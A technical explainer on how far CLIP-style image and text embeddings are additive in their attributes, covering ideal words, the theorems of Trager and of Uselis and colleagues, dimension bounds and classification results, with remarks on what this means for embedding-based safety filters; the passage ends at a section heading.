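# Linear compositional structure in CLIP-style embeddings and what it means for security

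## What are CLIP embeddings, and what does it mean for them to be linear?

CLIP (short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that one can picture as a point or an arrow in a space of that many dimensions. Training puts a photograph's embedding close to the embedding of a caption that fits it. Image and text embeddings lie in the same space, called the joint space, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence by measuring the angle between their embeddings. Image search, content filters, image generators and chat models that accept pictures all use CLIP or its successors, the CLIP-style models.

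CLIP's joint space is more orderly than the training objective would suggest at first sight. The difference between the embeddings of "a red car" and "a blue car" is roughly the same as the difference between those of "a red house" and "a blue house", as though colour had its own vector that one could add or subtract. This is useful for searching and editing images. It also matters for security whether concepts such as "violent" or "sexual" have such vectors, because if they do, a defender could subtract them and an attacker could add them. The answer depends heavily on which of CLIP's vectors "embedding" refers to and on what "linear" means, and people use both terms loosely.

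### Two encoders and one loss

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two networks from scratch on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. For the image encoder, they tried both convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process the patches as a sequence. The text encoder is also a Transformer. It reads a caption as tokens (word pieces) between a start marker and an end marker, and its state at the end marker is used as a summary of the caption. A linear map takes each encoder's summary into the joint space. The last step divides each vector by its length, so all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1.

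Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the words of an image's caption. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted the words while ignoring their order. They then replaced word prediction with the easier task of picking the right caption, which made the baseline another four times as efficient.

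The easier task works like this. Take a batch of $N$ matching pairs, and write $v_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $u_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$. Since both have length 1, their inner product $v_i \cdot u_j$ equals the cosine of the angle between them, known as the cosine similarity: 1 when the arrows coincide, 0 when they stand at right angles. The contrastive loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{v_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{v_j\cdot u_i/\tau}}\right].$$

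The left-hand fraction is the model's probability for the correct caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is its probability for the correct image for caption $i$, out of all the images. Training lowers $L$ by raising the cosines of matching pairs and lowering those of the $N^2-N$ mismatched pairs. In the original run, $N$ was 32,768.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects the odds between two captions. It started at 0.07 and was adjusted during training, with a floor of 0.01. At the floor, a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than a rival's is favored by $e^5$, or nearly 150, to one. A small gap between two cosines can therefore be much more informative than the raw value of either, which matters when setting a threshold on a single cosine.

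The formula has no term for colours, objects or any other attribute, so any additive structure in the space must come from the data and the inner product together.

*When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes this two-encoder recipe as the dominant way to learn general-purpose visual representations, and extends one such model from images to video and sound. The families in use differ mainly in loss, data and size. OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, EVA-CLIP and DFN stay fairly close to the original. Google's SigLIP changes the loss by treating every image–caption pairing in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question, so the captions' probabilities no longer have to sum to one (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*). SigLIP 2 keeps that loss and adds several others, including ones for writing captions and filling in masked patches. At the ViT-B/16 size and the same image resolution, it reaches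 78.2% on ImageNet without labelled examples, against 68.3% for OpenAI's CLIP. Other families include Meta's Perception Encoder and Apple's MobileCLIP2 (Faghri, Vasu and colleagues, 2025), the latest in a line of small models that need 3 to 15 milliseconds per input. All of these models compare images and texts through an inner product, so the definitions below apply to all of them, but a measurement made on OpenAI's 2021 model may not hold for SigLIP 2.

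### A caption as a linear classifier

CLIP can sort images into categories for which nobody has given it labelled examples, a procedure called zero-shot classification. Write one caption per category, say "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", embed both, and assign each image to the caption with the higher cosine. With caption embeddings $u_{cat}$ and $u_{dog}$, an image $v$ counts as a cat when

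$$v\cdot(u_{cat}-u_{dog})>0.$$

The boundary between two captions is flat and perpendicular to the difference between their embeddings. Radford and colleagues point out that this classifier is ordinary logistic regression, except that its weights come from the text encoder instead of labelled data. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) also treats prompts as linear probes on the image embedding. The best 2021 model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet with this method, matching the supervised network ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

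Changing the wording of the caption moves the boundary. "Boxer" on its own could mean a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet by using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label. They gained another 3.5 points by embedding 80 different templates per class ("a photo of a big…", "a photo of a small…") and averaging the results, which reduces the differences between templates and keeps what they share.

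The boundary a caption defines is usually not the best one available. On most of the test datasets in the CLIP paper, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below that of a linear classifier fitted to labelled images, using the same image embeddings. The embeddings contained the information needed to separate the classes more accurately, but the captions put the boundary in a poor place. A filter built from the caption "a violent image" has the same problem.

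### Three places where people read "CLIP space"

"CLIP embeddings" usually means the final vectors in the joint image-text space, which the training loss compares by cosine similarity. Search and zero-shot classification use these vectors, but two of the systems that matter most for safety use representations from elsewhere in the model.

Image generators use the text encoder's token states, which are the vectors it holds for each token before the caption is reduced to a single vector. Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, has two CLIP-style text encoders. *Quantitative Comparison of Fine-Tuning Techniques for Pretrained Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one encoder produces 768 numbers for each of 77 token positions and the other produces 1,280, which are joined into a 77 × 2,048 array. The generator uses this array at every layer through a mechanism called cross-attention,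 and it separately receives a single pooled vector for the whole caption. The two inputs can be changed separately. For example, *HyFL-CLIP* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces part of the token array but leaves the pooled vector unchanged.

The token states also have a different structure from the final embedding. The text encoder uses masked attention, so each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "a red car" and "a red house", the state at "red" is the same, and the two prompts differ only from the noun onwards. The end marker comes after the whole caption, so its state can draw on all of it, and the joint embedding is computed from that state alone. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) found additive structure in the final embeddings, but to steer Stable Diffusion it had to redo the calculation on the token states, concatenated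 into one long vector. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, follows earlier safeguards in estimating its "unsafe" directions from pooled embeddings. Whether such directions fit the token states that the generator takes as input is an important empirical question.

Multimodal chat models take their image input from inside the image encoder, typically as hundreds of patch vectors per image, which keep local detail that one pooled vector can lose. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such models from 70 vision encoders and three language models, using a typical training procedure. At first, the encoder stays frozen while they train a small network, the projector, to convert its features into inputs for the language model. They then train the projector and language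 model together.

Those patch vectors can behave quite differently from the joint embedding. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, found that their contrastively trained model had excellent features for chat and spatial tasks, but in its intermediate layers, with different layers best for different tasks. They needed extra training to bring those features to the output. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) reports that when a sentence refers to one object in a picture, the patches covering that object tend to have *low* similarity to the sentence's embedding. In one SigLIP model with 729 patches per image, these patches' ranks cluster near 729, the least similar. OpenAI's CLIP and MetaCLIP show the same reversal. *TIPSv2* (2026), which introduces a newer family of models, calls matching patches to text a basic ability that such models still struggle with.

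A direction that clearly marks "knife" in the joint space may carry little information about knives, or even indicate the opposite, in the patch embeddings that a chat model receives. A defence that works on final embeddings may have no effect on a generator, though it could also work, since the same network computes the final embedding. One has to test the defence on the representations that the system uses.

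### Separable, directional, additive

"Linear" has at least three meanings in this literature. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) defines them formally. Here $z$ is the combination of attribute values that describes an input, such as (red, car), and $\phi(z)$ is the input's embedding.

- **Linear separability** means that a flat boundary can tell the values of an attribute apart: all the red things on one side, all the blue things on the other.
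- **Directional linearity** is about what happens when one attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. If $z$ and $z'$ differ only in that red has become blue, then $\phi(z')-\phi(z)=\alpha\,v_{red\to blue}$. The concept direction $v_{red\to blue}$ is the same for every such pair, and the amount $\alpha$ may vary from pair to pair. (Sonthalia and colleagues let $\alpha$ be any real number. For the shift to go the same *way* each time, it has to be positive.)
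- **Additive linearity** fixes the amount as well, so that $\phi(z')-\phi(z)=v_{red\to blue}$ every time. An embedding is then a sum with one vector per attribute value.

Additive linearity is the strongest of these, since it gives every attribute a fixed shift. Separability is by far the weakest, and it is easy to achieve in high dimensions. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 513 points in general position into any two groups, even meaningless ones. A separability result therefore needs to be tested on new examples. Even if it holds up, it shows only that the attribute can be read from the embedding. As Sonthalia and colleagues note, it does not guarantee a consistent direction for changing the attribute.

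### Ideal words

If embeddings are sums, one would like to know the summands. A natural guess for the "red" part is the embedding of the word "red", but that isn't it. Trager and colleagues get the parts by averaging over combinations, and call the results ideal words. For a grid of colours and objects in which every combination counts equally, let $u_0$ be the mean of all the embeddings. The ideal word for red is then

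$$u_{red}=\frac{1}{n_{obj}}\sum_{o}u_{(red,\,o)}-u_0,$$

the average of everything red, minus the overall mean. The ideal word for an object has the same form with the roles swapped, and the reconstruction of a red car is $u_0+u_{red}+u_{car}$. Trager and colleagues prove that no other additive scheme comes closer to the original embeddings in total squared error.

Their general formula gives each attribute value $z_i$ a positive weight $\alpha_{z_i}$, with the weights of each attribute summing to 1, and gives each combination the product $\beta_z$ of its weights:

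$$u_0=\sum_z \beta_z u_z,\qquad u_{z_i}=\frac{1}{\alpha_{z_i}}\sum_{z':\,z'_i=z_i}\beta_{z'}u_{z'}-u_0.$$

The weights are useful for phrases like "green house", whose embedding may be close to those of greenhouses and skew the average for "green". Giving "house" a smaller weight reduces this effect.

Subtracting the mean makes the ideal words unique. Without that step, one could add any vector to all the colours, subtract it from all the objects, and get the same sums. But it also makes each ideal word relative to a list. "Red" out of {red, blue} and "red" out of {red, green, yellow} are different vectors, because the ideal words for the values on a list must sum to zero. Likewise, the vector for "violent" will depend on which alternatives are listed with it.

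In a made-up two-dimensional example, the red car is at (1, 1), the blue car at (3, 1), the red house at (1, 4) and the blue house at (3, 4). The mean is (2, 2.5). The two red things average (1, 2.5), and subtracting the mean gives red = (−1, 0). Likewise, the two cars average (2, 1), so car = (0, −1.5). The mean plus red plus car is (2, 2.5) + (−1, 0) + (0, −1.5) = (1, 1), which is exactly the embedding of the red car. With blue = (1, 0) and house = (0, 1.5), the same method gives the other three embeddings exactly.

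Now move the red house a little to the right, to (1.4, 4), and work out the ideal words again.

| | Embedding | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| red car | (1, 1) | (1.1, 1) |
| blue car | (3, 1) | (2.9, 1) |
| red house | (1.4, 4) | (1.3, 4) |
| blue house | (3, 4) | (3.1, 4) |

The fit is off by 0.1 at every corner, although only one corner moved, because least squares spreads the misfit evenly over a two-by-two grid. We can therefore tell from the size of the errors that some combination doesn't fit, but not which one.

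The altered grid also shows how the three notions differ. Turning red into blue shifts the car by (2, 0) and the house by (1.6, 0). These shifts have the same direction but different lengths, so colour is directional but not additive. Turning a car into a house shifts the blue one by (0, 3) and the red one by (0.4, 3). These arrows aren't parallel, so the object attribute is no longer strictly directional, even though a horizontal line at height 2.5 still separates cars from houses perfectly. The tilt here is slight (the cosine between the arrows is 0.99), but it could be much larger without affecting separability. If the red house moved to (−20, 4), the two car-to-house arrows would be about 82 degrees apart and the same line would still work, so a classifier's perfect score doesn't show whether the arrows are close to parallel.

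Directional and additive linearity are closely related. Suppose colour and object each had a fixed direction, and the two directions weren't parallel. Going from the red car to the blue house must lead to the same point whether the colour or the object changes first. That is possible only if the colour shift is equally long for cars and for houses, which is additivity. So the two notions differ only when some attributes have a fixed direction and others don't, or when two directions coincide.

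Real CLIP embeddings also all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. A parallelogram with all four corners on a sphere must be a rectangle. If the embeddings were exactly additive, the colour shift and the object shift would therefore have to be at right angles, which is one reason to expect real embeddings to be only approximately additive.

Even if the fit is only approximate, a program needs just one vector per attribute value instead of one per combination, because an image's inner product with "red car" is approximately the sum of its inner products with $u_0$, $u_{red}$ and $u_{car}$. For MIT-States, a dataset of photographs labelled with an adjective and a noun, Trager and colleagues could replace 28,175 caption embeddings with 360 ideal words.

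### What counts as an unsafe region

Neither CLIP's training loss nor the geometry of its embeddings defines harm. Someone has to define which region of the joint space is unsafe, either by choosing a classifier and a threshold or by fitting a classifier to a labelled dataset. The simplest rule uses a caption embedding $u_{harm}$ and a threshold $t$, and an image with embedding $v$ counts as unsafe when $v\cdot u_{harm}\geq t$. On the unit sphere, this region is a cap centred on $u_{harm}$. Lowering $t$ expands the cap to include images that previously counted as safe, and rewording the caption moves it. For example, an image whose cosine similarity with $u_{harm}$ is 0.24 is unsafe at a threshold of 0.2 but safe at 0.3.

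The lists behind such rules differ in what they cover. *Keep It CALM* uses seven categories (harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual, shocking, violence), with 30 terms for each and harmless terms as matched controls. *InGuard* (2026), a guardrail for image generators, uses 34 terms in English and Chinese, of which 13 are pornographic, 11 are about gore, and 10 name characters protected as intellectual property. InGuard's rule therefore targets a harmless drawing of a protected cartoon character but not a hateful slogan without blood or nudity, while *Keep It CALM*'s list covers only the slogan.

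Both lists are used to build an unsafe subspace, which is the span of the embeddings of chosen terms. Unlike a region, a subspace only gives directions that one might remove from an embedding. Deciding how far along those directions an image must lie to count as harmful again requires a threshold. An input can also cross a classifier's boundary with no change visible to a human, and an image can become much more harmful without crossing it. The claim that an attack "moved an image into the unsafe region" therefore depends on the encoder, the rule and the cut-off used.

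## Why would contrastive training make attributes add up?

There are two main arguments for why attribute vectors should add up, even though CLIP's loss has no term for attributes. Trager and colleagues show that caption embeddings must be sums of attribute vectors if the attributes are independent in a certain probabilistic sense. Uselis and colleagues show that the same must hold for image embeddings if classifiers trained on a few combinations of attributes work on all the others. Both results are theorems about idealised models, so how much of either applies to a trained model needs careful checking.

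### From products to sums

The softmax in CLIP's loss turns inner products into probabilities. Let $u_x$ be the embedding of caption $x$ and $v_y$ the embedding of image $y$, with the temperature absorbed into the vectors. The model's probability for the caption given the image is proportional to $e^{u_x\cdot v_y}$, and so is its probability for the image given the caption. Trager and colleagues point out that exactly one joint distribution fits both:

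$$\log p(x,y)=u_x\cdot v_y+c,$$

with the same constant $c$ for every pair.

Now take a grid of captions, one for each colour and object, and suppose that for every image the probability splits into factors:

$$p(x_{(colour,\,object)},\,y)=q_0(y)\;q_1(colour,y)\;q_2(object,y).$$

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the inner product of a caption with image $y$ is a term for the image plus a term for the colour plus a term for the object. Averaging over the grid, as one does to find ideal words, shows that $u_0+u_{red}+u_{car}$ has the same inner product with every image embedding as the embedding of "a red car" does. If the image embeddings span the whole space, two vectors with the same inner product with all of them must be equal, so the caption embedding equals the sum. The argument also works in reverse, since exponentiating a sum gives a product.

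The factorisation means that the attributes are conditionally independent given the image. Once the image is fixed, learning that the caption's object is a car doesn't change the probability that its colour is red. The theorem is that caption embeddings are additive if and only if the attributes are conditionally independent given each image, under the model's own probabilities.

With two colours and two objects, one can write the whole thing in a line:

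$$(u_{red\,car}-u_{blue\,car}-u_{red\,house}+u_{blue\,house})\cdot v_y=\log\frac{p(red\,car\mid y)\;p(blue\,house\mid y)}{p(blue\,car\mid y)\;p(red\,house\mid y)}.$$

The vector in brackets is zero when the embeddings of the four captions form a parallelogram, and the right-hand side is zero when the odds of red against blue are the same for cars as for houses. If the image embeddings didn't span the space, the vector in brackets could still be non-zero in directions orthogonal to every image embedding. This wouldn't affect search or zero-shot classification, but it might affect a system that takes text embeddings as its input.

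This equivalence only restates additivity in terms of probability. To explain why additivity arises, we also need the fact that training pushes the model's probabilities towards those of the data. If attributes in the data are nearly independent in the sense the equivalence requires, the learned embeddings should be nearly additive. Trager and colleagues don't quantify "nearly". They also note that the model can't match the data exactly, because its embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are captions or images, which limits the joint distributions it can express.

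### Which kind of dependence matters

Real attributes often depend on each other. Fire engines tend to be red, and people with beards tend to be men. Trager and colleagues concede that their condition "may not be obviously true in the real world", and they don't measure how badly it fails.

Some of this dependence turns out to be harmless, because CLIP doesn't learn the raw frequencies of captions. A common caption is the right answer more often, but it also turns up more often as a wrong one. With large batches and flexible enough encoders, the score that minimises the loss is, up to a constant,

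$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y),$$

which is known as the pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more often a caption and an image occur together than they would by chance. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) likewise treats the score as defining probabilities relative to the overall frequencies of images and captions. It cites a 2025 proof that, under conditional-independence and smoothness assumptions, one can approximate the pointwise mutual information to any accuracy.

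The caption appears on the right-hand side of that formula only in $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the image given the caption, so the result doesn't depend on how often people write "red fire engine". Additivity requires each attribute to multiply the probability of the image by its own factor, whatever the other attributes are.

This condition can fail too. The color of hair that people call red would be called orange on a car, so "red" doesn't have the same effect on the image in both cases. A photograph of a red car next to a blue house violates the condition more severely. It fits the captions "a red car" and "a blue house" well, but fits "a blue car" and "a red house" badly. The odds of red over blue then depend heavily on the object, and no additive set of caption embeddings can reproduce that dependence.

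Independence assumptions are common in this field, but they differ. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies when contrastive learning recovers the hidden factors behind its data, assumes those factors are statistically independent. That would rule out a correlation between red and fire engines, whereas Trager's condition concerns what remains uncertain once the image is given.

### Getting the label right is easier than adding up

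Conditional independence is a strong assumption, so Trager and colleagues also consider two weaker conditions. They call an image's probabilities *mode-disentangled* for an attribute if the attribute's most likely value is the same whatever the other attributes are, and *order-disentangled* if the whole ranking of its values stays the same. Conditional independence implies order-disentanglement, which implies mode-disentanglement. The two weaker conditions are equivalent when the attribute has only two values.

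Suppose an image has these made-up cosines with four captions, at CLIP's lowest temperature of 0.01:

| | Red | Blue | Odds of red against blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.30 | 0.25 | 148 to 1 |
| House | 0.20 | 0.19 | 2.7 to 1 |

Red scores higher than blue in both rows, and car scores higher than house in both columns, so the image is mode-disentangled for both attributes. Trager and colleagues prove that, for such an image, replacing the caption embeddings with their best additive approximations does not change the label. This is because a value that scores highest in every row or column also has the highest average. Here the averages are 0.25 for red and 0.22 for blue, and 0.275 for car and 0.195 for house, so the additive approximations also give the label "red car".

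The original scores, however, are far from additive. The odds of red are about 55 times higher for a car than for a house. This dependence barely shows in the probabilities, because the model assigns over 99% to "red car". But additivity is a condition on logarithms, so it also constrains the ratios between captions to which the model assigns very low probabilities. Sums of ideal words can therefore classify images well even in a space that isn't additive.

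Order-disentanglement gives a stronger result, but it has to hold for image embeddings in every direction on the sphere. Consider the arrow from "blue car" to "red car" and the arrow from "blue house" to "red house". If they weren't parallel, some direction would have a positive inner product with one and a negative inner product with the other, and an image there would rank the colours differently for cars and houses. So the arrows must point the same way. By the same reasoning, so must the two arrows from car to house. As in the earlier argument about reaching the blue house by two routes, the matching arrows must then also have equal lengths. (The exception is when all four captions lie on one line, but colour and object wouldn't then be separate attributes.)

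Photographs may not cover the whole sphere. With a finite set of images, the arrows only have to lie on the same side of each image's dividing plane, so they can still differ. Trager and colleagues expect the possible differences to shrink as the number of images grows. That seems right to me for the arrows' direction, but they give no rate.

### What generalising to new combinations requires

Uselis and colleagues train one linear classifier per attribute on a fixed image encoder's embeddings of some attribute combinations. Without assuming anything about how attributes are distributed, they ask what the embeddings must look like if the classifiers also work on the combinations left out. For example, a model that has seen many cats sitting on people must still recognise the person when the person is on the cat.

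The paper requires three properties. *Divisibility* means that the classifiers assign each combination a region of the space. *Transferability* means that classifiers trained on any acceptable subset of combinations label all combinations correctly. *Stability* means that classifiers trained on different acceptable subsets give the same probabilities for every input. Transferability implies divisibility, but the paper lists divisibility separately because it shows how much room the space needs.

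Their Proposition 1 covers $k$ attributes with two values each, and classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. The acceptable subsets are either all sets of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half the grid, or all sets containing one combination and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in one attribute. With three attributes, each subset has five of the eight combinations in the first case and four in the second. If the three properties hold, each embedding is the sum of one vector for each of its attribute values, and the shift from changing one attribute is at right angles to the shift from changing any other.

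The proof relies on the fact that gradient descent on separable data approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest possible empty strip between the two classes. If each class is extended to include all weighted averages of its examples, this boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes.

Suppose the attributes are colour (red or blue), object (car or house) and size (small or large), and a colour classifier is trained on a small red car and the three examples that differ from it in one attribute. The small blue car is the only blue example, so it must lie on the edge of the strip. Each combination in the grid is likewise the only one of its colour for some starting combination. By stability the boundary is the same for every starting combination, so all of them must lie on the edge of the strip. The classifier therefore gives all red things one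 score and all blue things another, whatever their object or size.

We still need to show that the shift from blue to red is always the same vector. The shortest line from the small blue car ends at a weighted average of the red examples, which might include the red house or the large red car. In the training set centred on the small blue car, the small red car is the only red example, and the shortest line has the same length and direction as before. Suppose the house has a share $\lambda$ in the first average and $\gamma$ in the second. Applying the object classifier to both lines gives $\lambda+\gamma=0$, and since shares can't be negative, both are zero. The same argument with the size classifier rules out the large car. The nearest red point to the small blue car is therefore the small red car, and the line between them is the colour shift, which the classifier alone determines.

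Changing the object from a car to a house leaves the colour score unchanged, so the object shift is perpendicular to the colour classifier's weights. Those weights are parallel to the colour shift, so the object and colour shifts are perpendicular to each other.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that additive embeddings with perpendicular shifts are enough for transferability and stability in the same setting. The number $2^{k-1}+1$ makes sense because the grid contains $2^{k-1}$ pairs that differ only in colour. Any larger set of combinations must include both members of some pair, and one such pair is enough to fix the right colour boundary.

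### How far the second argument reaches

This proof depends mainly on stability. Without it, the only assumption left is separability, which doesn't guarantee that attributes add up. Uselis and colleagues construct point sets in two and three dimensions that linear classifiers label without error, but in one of them the best additive fit accounts for only 32% of the variation. Adding more values per attribute doesn't fix this, because the regions for some combinations can become arbitrarily thin.

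But exact stability is a worst-case requirement that must hold for every acceptable subset and every input, and the paper itself calls it an idealisation. The paper leaves approximate stability to future work, so there is no result showing that nearly stable classifiers imply nearly additive embeddings. The proof also assumes that gradient descent has reached its limit, which real training only approaches.

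The necessity proof also covers only attributes with two values. When Uselis and colleagues test attributes with many values, they use what they call the natural extension of the binary structure. For attributes with more than two values, they do show that if embeddings are additive, one can in principle recover the parts from a small set of combinations and build correct classifiers from them. Ordinary training may not find those classifiers if the shifts aren't perpendicular.

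The theorem assumes a fixed encoder, which is probably its largest difference from CLIP. OpenAI trained both of CLIP's encoders together, once, on one dataset. Nobody retrains CLIP's classifiers on different subsets of combinations while keeping the image embeddings fixed, and in zero-shot use the classifiers are caption embeddings, which need not maximise the margin. The theorem describes what image embeddings must look like in a model that already generalises perfectly. It doesn't show that contrastive training produces such a model, and CLIP-style models often fail on unusual combinations.

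Some evidence suggests that training pushes embeddings toward this structure. In synthetic experiments with standard classification losses, Uselis and colleagues found that both linearity and right angles emerged in networks trained from scratch, especially as the number of attributes grew. They found the structure only partially in pretrained vision models.

### Counting dimensions

Three attributes with ten values each give 1,000 combinations. If their embeddings are additive, each one is the overall mean plus one ideal word per attribute. The ten ideal words of an attribute sum to zero, so they span at most nine dimensions, and all 1,000 embeddings together span at most $1+3\times 9=28$. In general, Trager and colleagues give the bound

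$$1+\sum_i (n_i-1)$$

for attributes with $n_i$ values. A thousand arbitrary vectors in a 768-dimensional space would normally span all 768 dimensions, so additivity is a strong claim that real embeddings could easily violate. For the 28,175 adjective–noun captions of MIT-States, the bound is 359.

Uselis and colleagues instead derive a minimum number of dimensions. For linear classifiers to identify every combination of $k$ attributes, the space must have $d\geq k$ dimensions, however many values each attribute has. Considering just two values per attribute is enough to show this. Each attribute then contributes one flat boundary, and the $k$ boundaries must divide the space into at least $2^k$ regions, which is impossible in fewer than $k$ dimensions. For example, three two-valued attributes need eight regions, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven.

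Three dimensions, the minimum, are enough for all 1,000 combinations if the ten values of each attribute are placed at ten points along that attribute's own axis. Between 3 and 28 dimensions, the values of a single attribute can either lie along a line, like sizes, or each have a direction of their own. As the number of attributes approaches the number of dimensions, the values of each attribute have to lie closer to a single line.

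Ideally, for a filter with a fixed threshold, each caption would have one constant score on all images that match it and a lower constant score on all images that don't. Uselis and colleagues prove that this condition, which is stricter than correct labeling, takes at least $1+k(n-1)$ dimensions for $k$ attributes with $n$ values each (leaving aside the special case where an attribute's scores sum to zero). For three attributes with ten values each, that is 28 again, now as a minimum. They also show that replacing such embeddings with their additive approximations would leave every score unchanged.

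By this count, a 512-dimensional space can hold at most 56 ten-valued attributes that vary freely. Captions describe far more attributes than that, so some scores must shift with the rest of the picture, which makes it harder to set a single threshold for "violent".

### When labels are nested

Both theorems apply only when attributes can vary independently, so that any value of one can go with any value of another. Many labels don't meet this condition because one label implies another. For example, every labrador is a dog, every dog is an animal, and every stabbing is an act of violence.

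Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. They use ImageNet photographs and the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a lexical database, to check whether each category is more similar to its subcategories than to unrelated categories. For image embeddings from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model, an average of about 3% of unrelated categories break this order. The figure for raw pixels is 26.5%, compared with 51% after shuffling the hierarchy, and an untrained image encoder does about as well as the pixels. The images therefore have some of this order before any training, but text embeddings acquire it only through training.

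One explanation is that the caption "dog" occurs with photographs of labradors, corgis and other breeds, and training pulls its embedding towards the average embedding of those photographs minus the average embedding of all photographs. The text embeddings then inherit the arrangement of the image averages. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which the image embeddings are fixed, only the text embeddings change, and a penalty on length replaces CLIP's normalisation. They get an exact formula with a linear version of the loss, but their proof for CLIP's actual loss requires a sufficiently strong penalty. In synthetic experiments, the text embeddings inherited the arrangement even when the penalty was weaker than the proof requires.

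The same mechanism could also transfer additive structure from images to text. If the average images for red cars, blue cars, red houses and blue houses formed a parallelogram, captions placed exactly at those averages would form one too. But Nguyen and colleagues prove only that an ordering of similarities transfers, and they do not explain where the ordering in the images comes from.

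## How closely do sums of attribute vectors match real embeddings?

No trained model meets the conditions of either theorem exactly, so real embeddings can only be approximately additive. Researchers tested the approximation first on captions and later on images, and the fit has looked worse as the tests became stricter. Sums of ideal words work well enough to replace captions in many classification tasks. For images, they account for roughly half of the variation that carries the attributes, and a direction found in one kind of image often fails in another.

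### Replacing captions with ideal words

Trager and colleagues first embedded small grids of captions with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model and projected the embeddings into three dimensions. If the embeddings are additive, three colours and two objects should form a triangular prism, and three two-valued attributes should form a box. The plots show roughly parallel edges. Swapping "a photo of a" for "a picture of a" gives only a short edge, as expected, since the meaning barely changes. The words "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" also form a regular shape, although none of them contains a separate word for gender.

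That last example is more convincing than the colour grids, because captions can form parallel edges simply by sharing words. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) found that additive structure exists before training when the attributes correspond to tokens, and otherwise emerges only with training. In one of its experiments, training destroyed structure that existed at the start. A prism formed by captions like "red car" and "red house" is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about colour.

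Classifying photographs is a harder test, because the sums have to match images as well as other captions. For MIT-States, Trager and colleagues compared using all 28,175 full captions with two methods that need only 360 vectors. One embeds the adjective and the noun in separate captions ("real words"), and the other averages the embeddings of the full captions to get ideal words. They repeated the comparison on UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes labelled by material and type.

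| | Method | Pair correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Full captions | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| | Real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| | Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos | Full captions | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| | Real words | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| | Ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

Ideal words outperform real words in every column. On MIT-States, they also outperform the full captions they approximate, but on UT Zappos the full captions do better on pairs.

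The MIT-States result is more a sign of a loose fit than a close one. If the caption embeddings were exact sums, ideal words would give every photograph the same label as the full captions, and the two accuracies would be equal. Ideal words instead score 3.8 points higher, so the sums differ from the caption embeddings by enough to change the label of at least 3.8% of the photographs. The changes are mostly for the better, probably because averaging cancels the quirks of individual captions, as averaging 80 templates did on ImageNet. Many of the 28,175 captions are also phrases that hardly anyone writes, so their embeddings may be poor to begin with.

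Averaging can also remove an attribute that should be irrelevant. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, zero-shot CLIP tells blond from dark hair with 87.6% accuracy overall, but only 72.8% in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender. For each hair colour, Trager and colleagues averaged the embeddings of captions for both genders, so that the gender part cancels. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 83.9% and the average fell slightly to 85.5%, which narrowed the gap from 14.9 points to 1.6. A more elaborate method, which projects out the irrelevant captions and then recalibrates, left a gap of 10.1 points.

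The same averaging helped less on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds against land or water. It shrank the gap from 39.1 points to 23.3, while the more elaborate method reached 15.7. Averaging removes the background from the captions, but the pictures still contain it. If the vector for "waterbird" points partly towards water, a land bird by a lake will still score too high as a waterbird.

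Trager and colleagues combined text and image embeddings to find pictures of a particular garment, given five example photographs and a description of the scene, such as a person wearing it on a couch. They embedded the description with the generic word "shirt", subtracted the mean image embedding of shirts, and added the mean image embedding of the particular shirt. This scored 37.0 on mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right picture always comes first. Without the subtraction, it scored 22.1. A method that trains a new word for each garment scored 28.4. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the joint space, with an offset between them called the modality gap. Subtracting one image embedding from another cancels this offset, so the difference can be added to a text embedding, whereas adding an image embedding alone would put the result in the wrong place.

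### Photographs don't come in grids

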